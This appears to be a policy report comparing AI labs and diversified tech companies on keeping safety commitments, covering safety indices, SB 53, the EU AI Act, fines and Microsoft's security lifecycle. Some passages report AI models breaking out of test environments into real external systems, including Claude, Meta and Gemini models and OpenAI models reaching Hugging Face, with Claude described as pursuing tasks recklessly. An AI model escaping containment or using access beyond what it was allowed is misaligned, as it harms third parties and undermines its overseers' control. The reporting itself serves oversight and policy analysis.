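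The specialized labs did worse on whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, the indicator most relevant to whether safety staff can constrain product teams. Only Google and a smaller company, Inflection, earned that point, partly because their documents described safety assessments as part of the pre-launch process for models. This is one of thirty indicators, and a company can describe such a process without following it. Still, if specialized labs were better at giving safety staff authority, one would expect the opposite result.

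The result also depends on which companies each group includes. Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI also specialized in developing AI models, but they scored only 13, 11 and 11 points. Including them lowers the specialized labs' average to 56%. Adding IBM (16 points) and Apple to the diversified group lowers its average to 58%, slightly above the labs'. Apple may not belong in that group, because it sells many kinds of product but organizes its staff mainly by function, such as design or hardware engineering, rather than by product division. Without Apple, the diversified average is 67%.

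Apple may also have scored low because it signed in July 2024, which left it only five months to publish anything before the cutoff, while the earliest signatories had seventeen. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that joined that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain the gap, and think the earliest signatories' ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments.

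The six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. That gap is three times as large as the gap within the Forum between the two specialized labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the four diversified companies. Being a rich frontier company watched by governments and journalists seems to predict a high score much better than being a specialized company does.

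### Where does xAI belong?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute collected public documents, news reports and companies' answers to a survey, up to June 3. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area.

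The six areas contain 37 indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give them. The institute turned the letter grades into numbers, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0, and averaged them.

| Company | Type | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Specialized | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | Specialized | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Diversified | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
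| Meta | Diversified | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Specialized | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Diversified | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | Unclear | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Specialized | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Specialized | F | 0.33 | F | F |

xAI began as a specialized lab, combined with the social network X in 2025, and became part of SpaceX four months before the experts received the evidence. If xAI counts as diversified, the specialized labs are ahead by 1.32 to 1.21. If it counts as specialized, the diversified companies are ahead by 1.40 to 1.21. A comparison that reverses when one company changes groups can't support a claim about either group.

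The specialized labs lead clearly among American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic average 2.47, while Google DeepMind and Meta average 1.67, or 1.33 if xAI is included with them. The labs that lower the worldwide average are Chinese and French, and none has published a safety framework. Chinese companies may rely more on government rules than on their own policies. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer, but the experts still marked companies down for leaving safety to the government.

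The institute did not include Microsoft or Amazon because it chose companies mainly by their models' rankings on a public leaderboard. Any conclusion about American diversified companies therefore rests on Google and Meta, plus xAI if it counts as diversified.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put xAI fourth with 1.23. xAI's score fell by almost half over the next year, during which it joined SpaceX. But the worst of the Grok scandal came before that merger, and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. Google DeepMind's and Meta's scores each rose by about a quarter of a point over the same year, while Anthropic's barely changed. The institute had revised some of its indicators, so small changes in score mean little.

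### Can a company get a good score and still behave badly?

Wang and colleagues' scores measure how well a company documents its safety work. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organizations that fight child sexual abuse. The researchers credited a constructive step even when a company's other behavior contradicted it. The messages in the New Mexico case, in which Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbot characters under 18, therefore would not have lost Meta the point even if they had been public by then.

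A single score for a whole company hides differences between its businesses. The researchers suspected that this is a particular problem with very large technology companies, which may improve in one business while regressing in another. For indicators about a particular model, they looked only at the company's flagship. A division could have launched an untested product on a smaller model without lowering the company's score, so the scores are least informative about the teams whose compliance is in question.

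A company with fewer kinds of products also has fewer promises it could break. For example, the commitment on marking AI-generated sound and images accounts for four of the 30 points, and companies that generate neither passed automatically. Anthropic, whose models mainly write text and code, got all four points. The four diversified companies did too, so the automatic pass doesn't explain their lower scores.

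The Future of Life Institute considers more than companies' own statements. Its experts gave xAI an F for current harms, citing the sexual images Grok made, and criticized OpenAI and Google over lawsuits that link chatbots to suicides. But the institute concedes that it has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

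Some of its indicators have little to do with how a company treats its products. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release open-weight models, because their customers can add their own safety controls. This complaint has some merit when a business customer adds those controls, but much less when someone downloads a model to misuse it.

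### The promises that all four leaders weakened

The index has better evidence about pledges to pause if models approach certain danger thresholds. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped theirs. Anthropic used to promise to pause on its own, but under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy it would only consider a pause, and its decision would depend partly on what its competitors do. One of the experts thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks at every company.

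A pledge to pause is among the most expensive promises an AI company can make, so it is a good test of whether specialized labs are more reliable. The index's top four companies all loosened theirs, and two of them are specialized labs. A pause may even be harder for a lab that depends on its models for all its income than for Google, which could rely on advertising revenue in the meantime.

But top management made these decisions openly. They show that specialization doesn't stop a company's leaders from changing a promise, but they aren't evidence of whether its product teams follow the promises that remain. A company with few divisions might still do better at that.

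OpenAI's leaders can also override its Safety Advisory Group, which advises them on dangerous capabilities. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove this power, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without top executives' agreement. On paper, neither company gives its safety staff clear authority to stop a launch that the chief executive wants.

OpenAI told the institute that staff across the company had been using one model for some time before outside testing of it finished. Several diversified companies have written policies that are similarly loose about internal use.

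### What else differs between the companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic came first and second among the six large American companies on the White House scorecard. If the order were random, those two would take the top two places one time in fifteen. This is weak evidence that specialization helps, and the calculation is only valid if the two labs are independent cases. They aren't, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought many of its ideas about safety with them.

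The two labs differ from the other four companies in more than specialization. They are much younger, with OpenAI founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, compared with 1975 for Microsoft. Young companies have fewer old products and fewer managers who built their careers before AI safety was a common concern. The founders of both labs also said they started them partly to develop AI safely. That attracts employees who care about safety and would notice a broken promise even if the company had many divisions.

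The companies also have different business models. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to their models, so their safety reports describe the product their business customers are buying. Meta earns almost all its money from advertising, and few advertisers consider model cards when choosing a social network. This difference alone could make Meta publish less, even if it tested its models just as carefully.

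Meta also has a chief executive who founded the company and controls most of its shareholder votes. With six companies and at least four such differences between them, no statistical method could separate the effect of having many divisions from the effects of the other differences.

Researchers could get better evidence by following one company as its structure changes. If a larger firm bought a specialized lab and the lab's founders, staff and models stayed the same, a drop in compliance would be easier to attribute to the new structure. Researchers could also compare divisions of the same company that differ in how closely they work with the central lab. Either study would require internal records of which launches needed a review and which got one, and no company publishes those records.

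### What employees say about large firms and small ones

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI, published between 2019 and August 2025. In more than 120 of them, companies gave responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. Staff described teams that were too small, and deadlines set by product groups that left time for only a superficial check. Most studies of this kind concern fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions, with little on catastrophic risks.

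The review found that startups have more trouble than large technology companies getting support for this work. In one 2021 study, people at small businesses and startups understood why they should test their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. Large companies more often had dedicated teams. This fits the argument that a big company can spread the cost of specialists across many products, and contradicts the idea that a small, focused company is naturally more careful.

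This finding relies on only six of the review's 161 studies, and the startups in them had little in common with OpenAI or Anthropic, which can afford large safety teams. Most of the 161 studies used interviews, typically with about 27 people, and only two ran controlled experiments. They therefore record what employees say and can't measure how often a company follows its rules. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research and might favor large companies, although their account of industry as a whole is unflattering.

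Small companies can also make ethical practices work. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study of German startups by Sloane and Zakrzewski, which found that ethical practices succeeded when people treated them as a shared responsibility and drew on the German tradition of group decision-making in companies.

Smith and colleagues studied product managers, who decide what a team builds and when it is ready. They interviewed 25 in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. Some interviewees, usually at larger and more specialized organizations, assumed that another team had already taken care of responsible AI. One, referred to as Peter, described all the teams and bureaucracy that a product passes through and said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this."

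Size could plausibly lead to a bypass through attitudes like Peter's, even when nobody is chasing a bonus or means to break a rule. A manager in a company of fifty people can find out in an afternoon whether anyone has tested the product, but a manager in a company with several legal, privacy and safety teams may reasonably believe that one of them has. Each of those teams may believe the same of the others.

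Bonuses and promotions do matter, however. Another interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff," which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes. In the survey, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle, but 77% said it was unclear what responsibility looked like. Only 14% had done any red-teaming or similar testing.

Respondents whose company had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having done such testing. The difference in likelihood is smaller. If 5% of respondents without a policy had done the testing, this ratio would imply that about 43% of those with one had, roughly nine times the share. The researchers adjusted for company size and industry, so the result doesn't simply reflect large companies having more policies. But the survey can't show that the policy caused the testing, because companies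 that care about safety are probably more likely both to write a policy and to pay for testing.

Other researchers had described product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether to act on an ethical concern. The managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards that senior leaders set. If the managers are right, clear instructions from headquarters should change what they do, and a division that ignores a safety commitment may do so because no one has explained what it requires.

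Many companies leave it to individual employees to explain ethical concerns. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) summarizes a study by Ali and colleagues (2023) of technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into products. It reports that these workers had trouble getting attention when a launch was near, and that their work was hard to express in the metrics companies use to measure success. Frequent reorganizations also cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. As a result, raising a concern became a personal risk, particularly for employees from marginalized backgrounds.

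Reorganizations are probably more disruptive in a company with many divisions, because reviewers depend on contacts in each of them. Google, for example, has repeatedly moved its responsible AI specialists. But employees at specialized labs also take a risk when they speak up. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies in the 2026 index that had published a whistleblower policy, yet the experts found that OpenAI's handling of whistleblowers fell short of its policy. They made the same criticism of Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba.

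Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI systems or do closely related work. Ten were at technology companies, including firms that do such testing for clients, and most of the others were at universities. Testing often began only after the product was finished and about to be released, when changes are most expensive. One tester at a social media company belonged to a group of four who each watched for a separate list of keywords and never discussed a broader goal. Such a group can complete every task and still miss any harm that isn't on a list.

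An outsourced tester said that his team's managers at first liked its attacks, which produced fake weather disasters that the managers thought might attract traffic, but later ordered the team to stop. "They were furious," he said. "They want the blue team to win," meaning the team that defends the system. This is one man's account of one project, and the study was not designed to compare large companies with small ones. But if managers can stop a test that is succeeding, a report that testers found no serious problems is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

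### When tests reached real systems

Specialized labs should have their greatest advantage in testing, because they employ many of the people who know most about dangerous capabilities. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems outside the company during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

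In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which did not include one that British government testers reported.

Models from diversified companies have also entered other companies' systems. Meta confirmed that one of its models did so during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

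These numbers don't show which company is the most careless. A company that runs a thousand such tests will probably have more accidents than one that runs ten, and none of the three has said how many it ran. Anthropic may also have looked harder for incidents or been more willing to disclose them. The 2026 index doesn't show which company is the most careless either, because its experts received their evidence in early June, eight weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure.

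The incidents do show that a company can fail badly without a distant division or an impatient product manager. Anthropic ranked first in the index and has fewer businesses than Google or Meta, yet its models still broke into strangers' computers. A compulsory launch review would not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened during the kind of testing that such a review depends on.

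## What does the law bind, and which part of the company answers?

The law can make a voluntary safety promise binding in two ways. A legislature can require companies to follow the policies they publish, as California did in 2025, or a regulator can treat a broken promise as a deceptive claim under ordinary consumer law.

The law binds a legal entity rather than a division. Google Search is part of Google, so if a search team breaks a rule that binds Google, Google answers for it even if headquarters didn't know. Waymo and xAI are themselves legal entities, so a law can bind either one without binding its parent or sister companies.

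### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on September 29, 2025, applies to "frontier developers". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer's own later fine-tuning counts toward that total. Most duties apply only to a large frontier developer, one that "together with its affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner.

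The rule on affiliates prevents a conglomerate from avoiding the law by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. A lab that earns $50 million counts as large if its parent earns $20 billion. But affiliates matter only for the size test, and the duties fall on the developer alone. SpaceX's revenue helps make xAI a large developer, yet SpaceX seems to have no duty to follow xAI's framework unless SpaceX trains its own frontier model.

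A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. Grok's sexual images and Meta's romantic chatbots would not qualify as catastrophic risks.

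The framework has to explain how the company reviews these risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry out the policy. However, SB 53 does not require the company to give anyone stop authority.

The developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Breaking the framework is a separate violation, with no exception for good faith. If a product team skips a required test, the company is liable even if its executives wanted the test done. Headquarters therefore has a legal reason to find out about bypasses, which it may have lacked when the framework was voluntary.

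SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments, including how much outsiders were involved in them, by the day it makes a new frontier model available to third parties. The only exception is for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Calling a free public release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would not postpone this duty.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders before it published a safety document, which is a harder case. Whether SB 53 required a report on the first day of that release depends on how much compute Google used to train Argon and whether the defenders had access mainly to evaluate it. Google may also have published the required summaries elsewhere.

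### Who can speak up?

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The duty to share the reports themselves should make it harder for staff to condense them before executives see them, as staff at BP did with the refineries' reports to the chief executive.

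SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably covers a tester in the central lab, but probably not a product manager who notices that her chatbot team skipped a test. She would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

Late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that critics objected to the narrower eligibility. Excluding contractors matters because companies sometimes hire outside firms to red-team their products.

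### The European Union's duties and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Its duties fall on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

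A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. Signatories must adopt a risk framework that describes how they allocate responsibility for serious risks.

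Commitment 8 explains what that allocation involves in three parts: defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) uses these parts as headings. Signatories must assign responsibilities at every level, from the board to the operational teams, and distinguish the people who manage a risk from those who oversee them and those who check the work. The commitment's examples of a healthy risk culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence for safety staff to give unbiased assessments.

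This commitment addresses the problems of a multidivisional company more directly than any other legal text discussed here. If a signatory paid product managers only for launches, or had its safety reviewers report to the executive whose model they were reviewing, the Commission could ask how that fits the commitment. But the company decides who gets which job, and the commitment does not stop a chief executive from overruling the people appointed.

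The European Commission lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Alibaba and Tencent are not on the list.

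Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice. He expected signatories to get lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta still has to obey the Act and must demonstrate its compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It therefore has the same legal duties as Google but never accepted Commitment 8.

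xAI did accept Commitment 8, although its published framework names nobody who approves a launch. It may have given the Commission a fuller document, since companies don't have to publish everything they submit.

### What would a fine do to a division?

California can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. For a company with $400 billion in revenue, the maximums are:

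| | SB 53, one violation | RAISE Act, one repeat violation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $3 million | $12 billion |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.00025% | 0.00075% | 3% |
| Time the company needs to take in that much revenue | 79 seconds | 4 minutes | 11 days |

California would need to prove 12,000 violations to reach the European maximum.

The division in the earlier example earns an extra $30 million by launching early. If it breaks SB 53 once and headquarters charges it the full $1 million fine, it still comes out $29 million ahead, so the fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

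With the European maximum, the launch is a bad bet for the whole firm once the chance of a fine exceeds

$30 million ÷ $12 billion = 0.25%

If the division bears only a fifth of the fine, its figure is 1.25%. Even so, a manager who understood these odds would probably wait for the test.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. Suppose the likely fine is 1% of that, or $120 million. The firm would then expect to lose money by launching early if the chance of a fine were above 25%. The division's share of the fine would be $24 million, less than it gains from the launch, so it would go ahead even if a fine were certain. A fine that would deter headquarters may therefore not deter the division unless headquarters charges it a larger share.

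The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. This could deter a product team more than a fine would, because the lost sales would reduce the division's own revenue, whereas a fine is charged first to the corporate accounts. Most of the damage from a Californian case might come from the evidence. If internal emails show that a company skipped a safety test, the lost customers and later lawsuits could cost it far more than the $1 million penalty.

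### Which company pays?

SB 53's penalty applies to the developer, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. American law usually protects a parent company from its subsidiary's liabilities, and a study of parent liability after the *Bestfoods* ruling found that this protection led to more pollution. The protection hardly matters for a $1 million fine, which any large developer could pay.

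Which part of the company answers matters more in Europe, where the maximum fine under the AI Act depends on the provider's turnover. If xAI LLC is the provider and had revenue of, say, $2 billion, a maximum fine of 3% would be $60 million. If the calculation included all of SpaceX, the maximum would be much higher. European competition law treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single economic unit. The Commission would probably argue for the same approach here, but no court has settled the question for AI models.

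Neither law fines the manager who made the decision, so any personal penalty is up to headquarters.

### Who falls outside?

Both laws put their main duties on the company that trained the model. MultiState (2025) notes that SB 53 applies to AI developers rather than businesses that use their tools to deal with customers. A bank that builds an adviser on Gemini has no duties under SB 53, and neither does a cloud provider that only hosts another firm's model.

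Microsoft would probably not violate the law by repeating its test in India, because OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI might have to publish a report when it supplied the model, even though it had advised against the test. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Microsoft's framework uses the same fraction, probably for this reason.

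The gap is smaller when the lab and the product team belong to the same company, but it remains. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves the developer to explain in its framework what counts. Giving an unchanged model access to users' bank accounts might not count as a substantial modification.

The European Code does better on this point. Its safety chapter covers models, not the systems built from them, but signatories must consider the software they can reasonably foresee surrounding a model. They also run quick tests at set points, which they choose themselves and may define by who has access or what the model's tools let it do. If Google defined a point by what the tools allow, connecting its assistant to bank accounts would require another test.

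SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. It is unclear whether any company's agreement with the Pentagon contains such terms.

### Rewriting a promise before breaking it

SB 53 allows a developer to make a material change to its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, the law would let a company loosen a test, launch the model the next day and tell the public weeks later. Leaving the old version on its website in the meantime would be risky, because the state could call that a misleading statement about compliance.

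SB 53 does not require the justification to be good. "Our competitors have dropped this test" would apparently be enough. Nothing in the law would have stopped the four leading developers from openly weakening their pledges to pause.

The duty to comply may even encourage companies to make vague commitments. A promise of "appropriate" testing is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run a particular test within ten days, so a company's lawyers have reason to prefer the vaguer wording. A vague rule also gives product teams more room to decide that it doesn't apply to them.

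Europe's Code sets tighter limits on how companies rewrite their frameworks. Signatories have to keep them at least "state-of-the-art" and include a changelog with each update explaining what changed and why. A company that removed a test its competitors still used would have trouble meeting that standard, though the standard might drop if they all removed it.

There is still a reasonable case for California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own safety practices and the government checking their claims. The questions Ziosi leaves open include how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies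 the law should cover.

A required justification also helps people inside the company. A safety team that objects to weakening a test can ask an executive to sign a public explanation for the change, which may be embarrassing enough that the company keeps the test as it is.

### Deceptive claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, under a law much older than AI. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, but not that the company meant to mislead anyone.

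This power covers much of what SB 53 leaves out. It has no compute threshold, and it applies to shopping assistants as well as frontier models, including products built on another company's model. The FTC can also sometimes treat closely connected companies as a single enterprise, which makes it harder for a parent to blame a subsidiary.

A framework about biological weapons is an awkward basis for a deception case, because the company could argue that few people choose a chatbot because of it. A claim that a product is safe for teenagers is much easier to use. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company later violates that order.

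In 2024 the FTC accused a small company, DoNotPay, of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC seems to have brought no public case so far that treats a frontier safety framework as a deceptive claim. States have similar powers and can win much larger sums, as New Mexico did in its judgment against Meta.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

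New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment brought the act close to California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Carnegie Endowment considers this an example of states aligning their rules rather than each adopting different ones.

Some differences remain. New York's regulators can write their own detailed rules, which might let them deal with vague frameworks. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the RAISE Act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. The Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

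Illinois has since passed a law based on the other two, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes it as the first to require third-party audits. This requirement goes beyond the five large companies' frameworks, none of which promises an outside audit of compliance. Auditors who could see internal launch records might be able to calculate the compliance rate that Microsoft doesn't publish.

The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws, so far without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. In December 2025 an executive order directed the attorney general to form a task force that would challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic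 Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, is a more direct threat to SB 53. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three states' laws. An earlier draft would have blocked state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and created federal duties on catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

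In November one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed instead a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, so her version may be more likely to pass. A federal minimum would suit a company with many divisions less well than a single national rule, but the company would also find it harder to escape strict duties by lobbying Congress.

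### Enforcement so far

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which a product team's own staff could use to report the team.

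No fine has become public. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October. The draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Safety unit. A team of 36 can read frameworks and test some models, but it can hardly follow product launches across several of the world's largest companies.

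California has announced no penalty under SB 53, as far as is publicly known. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only on a catastrophic scale. Late amendments to the bill had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that caused actual harm.

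OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

From January 1, 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, and its attorney general must publish one on whistleblowers' complaints. Both reports will be anonymized and aggregated, so the public may learn how many complaints employees made but not which companies they worked for.

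## Which arrangements have made one rule hold across a whole company?

Microsoft, Wells Fargo, the US Navy and Facebook have each tried to make one rule hold across their units. The Navy's submarine safety rules have lasted six decades. Microsoft made its security rules compulsory in 2004, but its standards had slipped badly by 2023. Wells Fargo and Facebook made their largest changes under pressure from regulators. None of these rules concerned dangerous AI models, but all four organizations had to get people with deadlines and targets to put a common rule first.

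### Microsoft's security program

In January 2002, after computer worms had spread through Microsoft's software, its chairman, Bill Gates, sent a memo to every full-time employee. He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register, which printed the memo in full, suspected it was a "PR smokescreen".

Microsoft followed the memo with "security pushes", in which whole product teams took training and reviewed code they had already written. Lipner and Howard, who describe the program from the inside in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005), wrote that the pushes significantly affected schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management. In 2004 Microsoft turned the lessons into a compulsory process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL).

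Under the SDL, a product team contacted the central security team while still planning the product and got an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The product team then worked out how someone might attack its software, ran tools that search for common coding errors, and reviewed the riskiest code by hand. The adviser stayed with the project until release.

Before the release, the central team carried out a Final Security Review, in which it interviewed the product team, tested the software against newly reported attacks on similar products, and hired outside testers for some major releases. It also rechecked bugs that the product team had first listed as security problems and later decided were harmless. This made it harder for a team under deadline pressure to dismiss a problem by reclassifying it.

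The adviser could certify the product, certify it with recorded exceptions, or refuse. Under *Phase 5*, the release chapter of Microsoft's published rules, a team that was refused could not release its product unless it fixed the problem or persuaded higher management to overrule the adviser. For an appeal, the adviser and the team wrote a joint report, which typically went to the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security. A team that falsely claimed its product was "Not subject to SDL" failed immediately, and both executives were told.

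The central team could therefore stop a project, though its decision could be appealed and any appeal left a written record. Microsoft (2010) also required the adviser to come from outside the project team and be free to report non-compliance without interference.

Michael Howard told eWeek in 2005 that the SDL was compulsory for about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped. The exempt products included some games for very young children. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Howard recalled that teams outside Windows complained at first that the process was too focused on Windows. Microsoft kept a single process but let the requirements vary by product.

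Microsoft also made the rules predictable. By 2012, it was introducing new requirements every six months and publishing them three months ahead. A product generally had to meet the requirements in force when its team registered for review, so managers could plan launches without expecting last-minute changes. The central team could still add a requirement at any time if a new threat emerged.

The early results were good. Windows Server 2003, which went through most of the process, needed fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000 had. Its web server needed only one in two years, for a component that was off by default. Although Lipner and Howard worked for Microsoft and had reason to praise the program, they called it premature to draw firm conclusions from such small samples. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the final review from that of the training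 and the new tools.

The process let teams postpone some requirements so they could release faster. Teams had to meet the privacy requirements before any public test version, but they could leave the security requirements until the final release. Under a version for products with short release cycles, teams could ship with some requirements unfinished for up to six months, or longer with an exception, according to Microsoft's *Appendix T*. An AI company that copied the rule on test versions would allow "experimental" releases like Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

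### How Microsoft's standards slipped

In September 2014 Microsoft broke up the central group that ran the program. It laid off some of the staff and split the rest between its cloud division and its legal department, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014).

Scott Charney, who led the group, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014) that he had designed the change and that it did not mean the company cared less about security. He said his team would stay responsible for the SDL across the company while working more closely with the engineers who mattered most. He also argued that a process built for boxed software with a three-year cycle no longer suited cloud services. These reasons were sensible, but the team that enforced the SDL in every division was now part of a single division.

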